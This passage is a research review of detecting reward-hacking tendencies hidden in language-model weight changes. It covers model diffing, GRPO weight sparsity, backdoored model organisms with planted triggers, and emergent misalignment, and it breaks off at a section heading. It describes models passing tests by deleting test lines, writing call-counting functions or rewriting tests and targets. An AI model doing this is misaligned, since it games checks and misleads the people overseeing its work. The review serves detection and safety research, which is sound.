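# Detecting small weight changes in language models that behaviour does not reveal

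## What does it mean that behaviour does not reveal a weight change?

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, usually several billion numbers that training adjusts little by little. Developers first train the model on general text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or write working code, and each round changes the weights. They check the result mostly by giving the model prompts and reading its answers. This check can miss unwanted changes, because training may have made some bad behaviour more likely while the answers to the test prompts look the same as before. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, therefore look for traces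 of such changes in the model's internal numbers.

Whether a weight change is hidden depends as much on the test as on the change, and understanding why requires knowing how a model uses its weights to produce text.

### From weights to text

Almost all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the computation in order. The program cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table of weights. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position by itself. Both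 multiply what they take from the stream by weight matrices, and both add their result back:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and only carries what the layers add. Activations are all the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, including those in the stream. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same.

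After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then picks a token, either by sampling from these probabilities or by always taking the most probable one (called temperature 0), appends it to the text and starts again. For a sense of scale, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

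For each position in the text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, but the reader sees only the token that was chosen.

### How training changes the weights

The base model is the model before the training in question. Subtracting its weights from the trained model's, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference, ΔW. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset or on a reward, and it has two main forms.

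In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training lowers a loss. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss as the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of −log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens). Lowering it makes the tokens of the supplied answer more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to do this while training far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and learns a change to add to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the thinnest case, the change is the product of a column and a row of 4,096 numbers each, so training sets only 8,192 numbers.

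Reinforcement learning supplies no answers, only a score for the answers that the model writes itself. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a scorer gives each answer a reward r, and each answer receives an advantage:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. To keep training stable, a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by changing the probabilities, and a penalty (the KL divergence) discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. The penalty applies to the probabilities of the text that the model samples, so it does not directly limit how far the weights move.

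When a program can check the answer, the reward needs no human judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16 answers and computed the reward for competition code by running the code against a fixed set of test cases. If one answer in a group passes (reward 1) and fifteen fail (reward 0), the formula gives the passing answer an advantage of about 3.9 and each failing one about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the lone success, however it came about. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out.

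GRPO cannot directly reward a trick until the model has tried it by chance at least once, but a long training run gives even rare tricks many chances to appear. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or over five million answers. A trick that the model tries once in 100,000 answers would appear about fifty times in a run of that length, but probably never in an evaluation of a thousand answers.

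### Reward hacking

According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), reward hacking happens when a model trained on a reward gets a high reward without completing the intended task. Training reinforces this behaviour exactly as it would a real solution, because only the reward determines what is reinforced.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) provides a concrete example. A coding agent receives func.py, which contains a function's name and arguments, and test.py, which it is told not to modify. It must write the function so that the tests pass. Some of the test files contradict themselves. They might require the same input to return 9 in one line and 10 in the next, which is impossible for a function that always gives the same output for the same input. The agent can still get a perfect score with a useless function, either by deleting the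 second line from test.py or by leaving the test file alone and writing a function that counts its calls and changes its answer on the second.

Reward hacking can arise without anyone planting it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports avoiding neural reward models (networks that learn to score answers) for reasoning tasks because models had exploited them during large-scale training. For detection, the important stage is before anyone observes a hack. A model has an exploit tendency if its probability of reward hacking is raised, whether or not anyone has seen it hack, and its weights could hold that tendency while its outputs look clean.

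### How a change stays out of sight

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations test only for what their designers had in mind. But even an evaluation that tests for the right behaviour can miss a change.

The simplest reason that behaviour does not reveal a weight change is that the changed behaviour is too rare. If a coding model never edited its tests before training and now does so in one task out of 20,000, an evaluation of 500 tasks will most likely contain no such edit. Even very large samples leave some doubt. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sampled 50,000 answers to one harmful request from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before its reinforcement learning. All 50,000 were refusals, which is still compatible with a true compliance rate of several in 100,000.

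A behaviour may also need a trigger, a string or topic in the prompt that switches it on. Goel and colleagues trained models to bring up a secret topic only after a particular code. One of them, built on Qwen3-8B, compares language models to basketball stars if the message begins with "Your SEP code is 432123". With the code 123456, or with no code, it answers the same question normally. When the researchers put twenty ordinary questions to such models and had another model guess the topic from the answers, the guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale. Asking more questions of the same kind would help little with a triggered behaviour, though it would help with one that is merely rare. The researchers planted these triggers, but one could conceivably arise by itself. For example, a model might learn to tamper with tests only when the test file is writable, and evaluations with locked files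 would never show it.

Third, a weight change can shift token probabilities without changing the text. Suppose that a hack begins with three unlikely tokens, and training raises the probability of each from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The hack becomes a thousand times more likely, going from one in a billion to one in a million, but ordinary testing will not find it in either case. The logit of each token, however, has risen by about 2.3 relative to the rest, which is a sizeable shift. At temperature 0, the text stays identical as long as the most likely token at each step stays the same. With random sampling, the shift will show eventually, so this case overlaps with that of behaviour that is merely rare, but an examiner who can see the logits need not wait for the hack to happen. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of a model fine-tuned on documents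 about baking cakes, which may give the token "cake" a higher probability in texts unrelated to cakes.

Reinforcement learning may often work by shifting probability towards answers that the model could already give. *DeepSeekMath* reports that it made the most common of several sampled answers correct more often, but did not make it more likely that at least one of them was correct. This result covers only honest mathematics in one model of 7 billion weights, and it does not show whether exploits grow in the same way.

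### Changes with no effect on any input

Some weight changes have no effect on a model's output. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons, so it stays the same if two neurons are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate every matrix that interacts with the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that two transformers with different weights may compute the same function.

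This case differs from the hidden changes above because the model's output probabilities are the same as before on every input. An exploit tendency is a fact about those probabilities, so there is none to find here. The size of a weight difference is therefore not a reliable guide to its importance, since a rotation can alter nearly every weight without changing the outputs. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a pure rotation, but part of an ordinary ΔW may also have no effect on the outputs, and a method that uses only the weights could mistake that part for a meaningful change.

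The condition "on any input" is strict, however. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is never active, whose outgoing weights can change without affecting the function. Saying that a neuron was inactive on every prompt tested is a much weaker claim. A neuron that is inactive on a million ordinary prompts may still fire on one that contains a trigger, and the change to its weights would then produce a hidden behaviour.

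### What an examiner has to work with

An outside user of a commercial model typically sees only its outputs. Some services also return output probabilities, at least for the most likely tokens, and these can reveal shifts that the text does not show. An examiner with the weights can run the model at will and record and alter its activations. Having the base model also helps, and an examiner can have it at any of these levels of access. The diffing agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* uses only the text that two models write. Diff Mining needs the logits of both models, and both must divide text into the same tokens. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents methods for two levels of access, one using the difference in weights and the other the difference in logits.

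Most methods for this problem need the base model, and the usual argument for using it is an analogy with software. Anthropic, presenting its own diff tool for models, explains that a programmer who approves an update to a million lines of code reads the fifty lines that changed. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* adds that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. This is plausible for a small fine-tune but less so for a long run of reinforcement learning.

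Google DeepMind researchers also tested directly whether access to the original model helps. They gave a model's answers a subtle new habit, such as different indentation in Python code, and compared an agent that saw both the original and altered models with one that saw only the altered model. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one trial it noticed the indentation, while the other agent reported that the model calls every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby. The model may well have had that habit, but the agent could not tell from the altered model's answers alone that the habit was already there before the change. The researchers produced the new habits by rewriting answers, not by changing weights, so the experiment tests only the value of having a model to compare against. In practice, the right base model may be hard to get. A developer may publish the model from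 before all fine-tuning but not the one from just before reinforcement learning, in which case the weight difference combines the effects of every stage since the published model.

### Model diffing and model organisms

Model diffing means comparing a model with its base model to find out what training changed. Researchers can compare the models' texts, logits, activations or weights. To test a method, they need cases where they already know the answer, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* lists models with inserted false facts and others that play a game of guessing a taboo word. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. A careful experiment also includes a control model, trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, so that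 researchers do not mistake the general effects of training for the hidden behaviour.

Model organisms have two known weaknesses as stand-ins for reward hacking that arises in training. Kocher and colleagues relay the argument that narrow fine-tuning makes a model unrealistically easy to detect, because all its training data promote the same behaviour. The other weakness is that the fine-tuning also changes behaviour it was not meant to change. Google DeepMind ran its agent on a version of Gemma-2-9b trained to assume that the user is female. The agent never found that assumption, but it reported that the model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and mentioned less often that it was an AI. The differences that the researchers spot-checked seemed real.

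## How large are the weight changes that training makes?

Reinforcement learning can leave 80% of a model's stored weights unchanged and still make a full-rank change to almost every weight matrix. Whether such a change counts as large depends on the measure and on how the computer rounds the weights, because rounding can make a change to nearly every weight look like a change to a few scattered ones.

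### Measures of size and rank

The relative norm compares the size of the weight difference with the size of the original weights. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the relative norm is

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F

where W is the base model's matrix. If every weight moves by 1% of its value, the relative norm is 1%. But if all weights are about equally large and one in 10,000 of them moves by its full value, the relative norm is also 1%. The measure cannot separate a faint change everywhere from a strong change in a few places. It can also be very small, about 0.03% in one small GRPO run.

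The share of weights changed is the number of non-zero entries in ΔW divided by the total number of entries. Papers usually report the share left unchanged and call it update sparsity. This measure ignores the size of each change, so a weight that moved by the smallest possible amount counts as much as one that doubled.

Rank describes the shape of the change. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

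ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps the part of the input along the direction v to a multiple of the output direction u. The vectors u and v are the singular vectors. The singular values σ give the strength of each piece and are listed in descending order. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

Rank and sparsity are separate properties. Changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but is a full-rank change, while a rank-1 LoRA change typically alters every entry.

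The weakness of rank is that it counts a negligible piece as fully as a dominant one. Stable rank corrects for this:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4, but its stable rank is only 103/100 = 1.03, because one singular value is much larger than the rest. If all four were 10, both measures would be 4. The gap can be much wider in a large matrix. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.1 has a rank of 4,096 and a stable rank of 1.41. For LoRA adapters such as those in AuditBench, the developer caps the rank in advance, so the stable rank is more informative. However, it does not measure the size of the change, since doubling ΔW leaves it unchanged.

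### Rounding in bfloat16

Developers commonly run and publish language models in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. It uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the mantissa selects one of 128 evenly spaced values in that range. Neighbouring values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are therefore 2^(e−7) apart. This gap is wider for larger weights. It is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

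Between 0.03125 and 0.0625, the values that the computer can store are 2^(−12), or about 0.00024, apart. One of them is 0.040039, and the computer rounds everything from about 0.039917 to 0.040161 to that value. Suppose that a weight starts at exactly 0.040039 and each training step adds 0.000001. Its stored value stays the same for about 122 steps, until the weight has moved 0.000122 and reached the edge of that interval. The stored value then jumps by about 0.00024, roughly twice the distance that the weight has actually moved.

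If training kept the weights only in bfloat16, these small steps would be lost, because the computer would round each one away. Training usually avoids this with mixed precision, in which the optimiser, the part of the training program that changes the weights, keeps a master copy in 32-bit numbers. Near 0.04, neighbouring 32-bit values are about 0.000000004 apart, so steps of 0.000001 add up. For each pass through the model, the program uses a copy of the weights rounded to bfloat16. A change can therefore build up in the master copy for a hundred steps while the bfloat16 copy stays the same.

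A change that rounding removes from the bfloat16 copy has no effect on that copy's behaviour, so it cannot hide an exploit there. However, rounding does conceal how close a weight is to jumping to the next bfloat16 value, and it badly distorts any count of changed weights.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The best measurements of single training steps come from engineers who wanted to save bandwidth. In large reinforcement learning systems, one group of machines updates the model and another generates the answers, so the system has to send the new weights from the first group to the second at every step. If few stored weights change, it can send only those. These measurements, and the studies of whole runs below, used models from ordinary training. None of the studies planted a hidden behaviour or checked for reward hacking.

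Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, saved the 32-bit master weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, at consecutive steps. About 85% of the weights received some update, nearly always between 0.0000001 and 0.000001 in size. The weights themselves are far larger, with two thirds between 0.01 and 0.1. After rounding to bfloat16, only 1.27% of the updated weights differed between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the next. That is about 1.1% of all weights, close to the 0.93% to 1.06% they measured on this model under three reinforcement learning algorithms. In other models, the share reached 2% to 3%.

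The worked example explains why the figure is about this size. If master weights lie at random positions within their rounding intervals, the chance that one step changes the rounded weight is the step size divided by the gap between rounded values. For a step of 0.000001, this is 0.4% at a weight of 0.04 and 1.6% at a weight of 0.01, where the gap is four times smaller. The calculation does not depend on what the model is learning.

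Miahi and Belilovsky reached the same explanation in a different way. They found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient (the signal the optimiser uses to decide which way to move a weight) at every step, so the sparsity does not come from a lack of gradients. The optimiser they studied, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so each update is close to the learning rate, which the developer sets, whether the gradient is large or small. With Adam's default settings, an update can never exceed ten times the learning rate. At the learning rate they used, 0.000003, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in five models were so large that a typical update was less than half a rounding gap.

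They measured even higher sparsity, with about 99% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged from one step to the next in models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights from three families. Over eight steps, more than 98% stayed the same. In a separate run with 32-bit master weights, the one-step figure stayed above 99.4% while the model's mathematics scores rose steadily, so a tiny share of changed weights per step doesn't mean that the model is learning little.

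### A whole run

Multiplying the one-step figure by the number of steps would overstate how many weights training changes, because the same weight may change many times, or change and then return. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) followed one run of a 7-billion-weight model through 21 saved checkpoints, each many steps apart. On average, 7% of the weights differed between one checkpoint and the next. Those changes add up to more than 100%, but only 23% of the weights differed between the start and the end. The researchers estimate that another 8% changed and then returned to their original values.

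Their main result comes from ten such before-and-after comparisons of public models. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. "Reinforcement learning" is used broadly here, since four of the ten models learned from answers they wrote during training, as in GRPO, and the other six from fixed collections of rated answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large model that went through more than 8,000 steps of GRPO, kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged. The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of the weights changing in nearly every matrix. In the four models for which the researchers report the rank of the changes, the average was above 99% of the maximum.

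These percentages depend on when two numbers count as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that no fixed tolerance suits bfloat16, because the gaps between its representable values grow with the size of the number. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 passes through about 134 representable values, yet the fixed rule counts it as unchanged. They also point out that the rule can report a change between two large numbers that round to the same bfloat16 value, but this cannot happen when both models are already in bfloat16. For published models, the rule can therefore only overcount unchanged weights, and only among weights below about 0.002, because above that size even the smallest possible change exceeds the tolerance.

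How much the choice of tolerance matters depends on the model. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues report that lowering the tolerance to 0.00000001 reduces the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5% in one model built on Mistral-7B, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in the GRPO model from DeepSeekMath.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if the two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it changes only a small part of the model does not hold in general.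 Two long reinforcement learning runs on a 1.5-billion-weight model, at least one of them over 3,000 steps, changed the largest share of weights, more than 60% each.

| What the comparison spans | Share of stored weights that changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One step, Qwen3-8B | about 1% | Ruan and colleagues |
| Eight steps, five models | under 2% | Miahi and Belilovsky |
| Neighbouring saved checkpoints, one 7B model | about 7% (fixed tolerance) | Mukherjee and colleagues |
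| Whole run, reinforcement learning | 8% to 64% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Whole run, supervised fine-tuning | 81% to 99% | Zhu and colleagues |

Mukherjee and colleagues trained two models a second time from the same starting point, but froze every weight that had ended the first run unchanged. The second versions did as well as the first or slightly better (72.2% against 69.8% on a set of mathematics problems). They also matched the first versions on 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights, but those figures include the frozen weights, which match automatically. The test scores are better evidence that the visible changes are enough to account for what the models learned, at least for the skills tested.

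The nearly full rank could come from rounding, even if training changed the weights in very few directions. Suppose that training produced a rank-1 change and the computer then rounded the new weights to bfloat16. Many small changes would vanish and others would grow to the full gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, so the stored difference would be sparse and almost certainly full rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which rank-1 LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning, so very few directions may be enough. Stable ranks would help to show whether rounding explains the result, but Mukherjee and colleagues give only plain ranks.

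### Why supervised fine-tuning changes more

Mukherjee and colleagues first tested whether the rules that hold a model close to its starting point explain why so many weights stay unchanged. Two GRPO runs, one with the KL penalty and one without, left 69.8% and 68.8% of the weights unchanged, so the penalty made almost no difference. The source of the training text seemed to matter much more. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 90% unchanged. DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. The proposed explanation is that text a model already finds probable requires little adjustment, and reinforcement learning mostly trains on such text.

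The learning rate is a rival explanation, or at least part of the same one. Developers typically use lower rates for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that their GRPO runs became unstable above about 0.000005. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are kept in 32-bit numbers. Many comparisons of the two kinds of training use public models whose developers chose different rates, so they cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the rate.

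Zhu and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that rounding explains everything, and their argument is good for long runs. Rounding can explain why 99% of weights look unchanged after one step, but not why a third still do after thousands, because the master weights keep every small update. A weight near 0.04 that moved by 0.000001 in the same direction for 3,000 steps would cross about twelve gaps. If a weight's stored value is the same after such a run, its updates must have been much smaller than that or must have cancelled out.

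This difference matters for model organisms, which researchers often build by supervised fine-tuning on text that the model did not write. Such training tends to change nearly every weight. An exploit tendency that arose in reinforcement learning would probably come from a sparser and weaker change, so a method that works on the organism might miss it.

### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also examined how training changed the main singular directions of the original matrix W, those with the largest singular values. Reinforcement learning rotated these directions only slightly and left the singular values almost identical. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions much further and visibly changed the values. One comparison used two versions of a 14-billion-weight model with similar mathematics scores, so the difference does not simply reflect how much each had learned. The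 pattern also held for models trained as agents, including one for software engineering.

Part of this follows from size alone. By a standard theorem, no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, and a similar bound limits the rotation. A small change in any direction will therefore leave the main structure nearly intact, so showing that reinforcement learning avoids the main directions requires looking at where the individual changes occur.

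The researchers rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest singular directions and marked the positions with the largest entries, which they call principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these positions less often than chance would predict, and changed positions with small original weights more often. They attribute this to the geometry of the trained model, because each step can change the output probabilities only slightly, which favours directions that affect the outputs weakly. However, rounding would contribute to the same pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. The researchers acknowledge that small weights change more easily for this reason, but a count of changed bfloat16 values cannot fully separate the two causes.

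An experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base gives firmer evidence that the starting weights determine the pattern. Zhu and colleagues rotated matrices and reordered attention heads in chosen layers without changing the model's outputs, then trained the model. The overlap with the positions changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. The rotation also changes which individual weights are large and small, so this result is compatible with either cause.

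Separate training runs also show this dependence on the starting model. Five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, on different data and partly with different algorithms, had changes in many of the same weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns. These stripes were visible early in training and filled in as it continued. Such stripes in a suspect model therefore probably reflect the base model. To tell whether an exploit caused any part of the pattern, an examiner would need a control model trained from the same starting weights.

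## Can a very small weight change carry a learned exploit?

A very small weight change in the right direction can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Far fewer experiments have tested whether the reward hacking that arises in training comes from such a change.

### Direction matters more than size

Write the changes to all the weights as one long list of numbers, δ. Let g be the gradient of a logit, the list of rates at which the logit rises as each weight rises. To first order,

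change in the logit ≈ g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d

where d is the number of weights. For a fixed norm ‖δ‖, this sum is largest when δ points along g, and it then equals ‖g‖‖δ‖. If δ points in a random direction, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical result is ‖g‖‖δ‖/√d. A change along the gradient therefore moves the logit about √d times as far as a random change of the same norm. For a model with 500 million weights, that is about 22,000 times. If a random change typically moves the logit by 0.0001, a change of the same norm along the gradient moves it by about 2.2, which makes an unlikely token roughly nine times as likely.

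Real training falls well short of this 22,000-fold advantage over a random change. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole change, which is safe only for small steps. It also assumes that the change only has to raise one logit on one prompt. Suppose training must raise one logit on each of 10,000 prompts, and the 10,000 gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The best compromise then moves each logit one hundredth as far as a change of the same size devoted to that logit alone, so the advantage drops from 22,000 to about 220. Real gradients overlap, which helps when the prompts need similar weight changes and hurts when they need conflicting ones.

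Adam's scaling turns the update away from the gradient g less than one might expect. It makes a single step close to the sign of g, and if the entries of g follow a bell curve, the cosine between g and its signs is still about 0.8. Noise probably has a larger effect. GRPO estimates each gradient from a handful of sampled answers, so part of every update is random.

### Weights and activations in one small run

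A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with about 500 million weights, measured this effect. The experimenter used GRPO to train the model to evaluate arithmetic expressions from left to right, and a program checked the final number. Two early attempts failed. In the first, the model gave its answer before working it out, and accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In the second, the model solved nearly every problem from the start, so it had nothing to learn from GRPO. After the experimenter added worked examples to the prompt and made the expressions harder, accuracy on new problems rose from 0.69 to 0.84 at temperature 0, and from 0.50 to 0.89 with random sampling.

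The weight change was very small, with a relative norm of about 0.03% averaged over the matrices, and it was almost the same in every layer. The experimenter then ran the same correct solutions through the base model and the trained model and compared their residual streams. The relative difference was close to zero at the first layer and grew steadily with depth, reaching about 0.25 in the last layer.

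Small changes can compound over many layers, so the experimenter tested whether any change of this size would have had the same effect. They added random noise to each matrix of the base model, scaled to match the size of the trained change. The noise moved the deep activations by roughly a quarter of a percent, about 100 times less than the trained change did. This ratio is not directly comparable with the 22,000 above, because it concerns whole activation vectors rather than one logit, but one would expect a much smaller ratio from training on many prompts.

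The change in activations was also mostly concentrated in a few directions. A single direction accounted for 40% to 50% of it in the early and middle layers, and five directions for 60% to 77%. This does not mean that the weight difference itself had low rank.

These figures come from one model, one toy task and one random seed. The experimenter gave both models the same text, so the comparison shows how they process tokens, not how they choose their own. The model learned honest arithmetic in this run. A separate run with a planted loophole was used to test probes, not to measure weights.

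### Steering vectors and rank-one adapters

Researchers can also restrict training to a tiny change and measure how much the model still learns. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the original weights and trained one steering vector per layer, which is added to the residual stream at every position and is the same whatever the prompt. They estimate that in a model with 8 billion weights, the vectors make up about 0.0016% of the parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as full reinforcement learning. The version without instruction training rose from 1.1% to 70.4% with the vectors and to 76.5% with full training.

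Some of these gains come mainly from changing the first word of the answer. In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, mainly by making the answer begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without training the model, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured first word was "Step".

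In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Training them with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters reached only 83%. The starting score is uncertain because another table in the paper, which uses baselines from earlier work, gives the untrained model 88.2% on the same problems. That table's average over six mathematics benchmarks is more informative. It rose from 40.3 for the untrained model to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters and 55.2 with full training.

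However, a weight change with only thirteen trained numbers is not necessarily small, because it can alter nearly every weight. Each number scales a fixed random mixture of a matrix's strongest singular directions, and many matrices share the same number. Steering vectors are also short lists of numbers that can have a large effect on a model's activations.

Researchers have applied the same tools to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by fine-tuning a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge whether the answers were both harmful and coherent. They chose the bad data on purpose, so the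 result is a model organism.

Again, the adapter was strong despite its low rank. LoRA multiplies the product of its two thin matrices by a scaling factor, which by the usual rule was 256 for this adapter, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters the researchers also trained. The behaviour was also sensitive to irrelevant features of the data. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to stop the misbehaviour permanently, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, further bad advice could bring the misbehaviour back.

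Higher rank does not necessarily make such behaviour broader. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. The share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell with each increase in rank, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning gave results similar to those of the high-rank adapters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that even a single steering vector derived from a narrow task can produce such behaviour, though its severity varied considerably between models.

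### From "could encode" to "does encode"

All of this concerns what a small weight change could encode. To show that such a change actually encodes a learned exploit, researchers would need a model that learned to hack in training and evidence linking the hacking to some part of its weight difference.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most suggestive case of a change that barely shows in behaviour. In its task, a model is given some numbers and must write an arithmetic expression that uses them to reach a target. The model submits both its solution and the test in separate files, so it can solve the problem, change the target or make the test always pass. The arithmetic is easy to check, so the researchers always know whether a passing answer is a hack.

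Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with GRPO. The resistant models were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them without being instructed to. Immediately after this fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. During the GRPO that followed, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near zero throughout.

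The fine-tuning must have left something in the weights of the two Qwen models that was hardly visible in their answers, which fits the definition of an exploit tendency. The fine-tuning also affected which hack they used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target. The size of the relevant part of the weight difference is unknown, because the same fine-tuning also taught the models the task.

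In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt and, for comparison, ran a clean version. At steps 20 and 80, they computed how each weight matrix had changed since the start of training and took the strongest output direction of that change (u₁ in its singular value decomposition). In the clean run, the cosine similarity between the step-20 and step-80 directions averaged about 0.8. In the hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

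The hacking run reached a reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so one measurement came before a complete change in behaviour and the other came after it. A model that switched from one honest task to another halfway through training might show the same rotation. The comparison therefore links hacking to a change of direction but does not identify a direction specific to hacking.

Deng and colleagues came closer to testing cause with an intervention. They took the main update directions from a short stretch of clean supervised training and forced all later gradients to stay within them. With one direction per matrix, the model did not fall into hacking within 400 steps. After two passes through the data, its true reward was 0.514, while the unconstrained model's had dropped to zero. This suggests that the hack needed directions that clean training did not use. But they did not test random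 directions, and any restriction this tight might have slowed the hack. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Rare large changes or small changes everywhere

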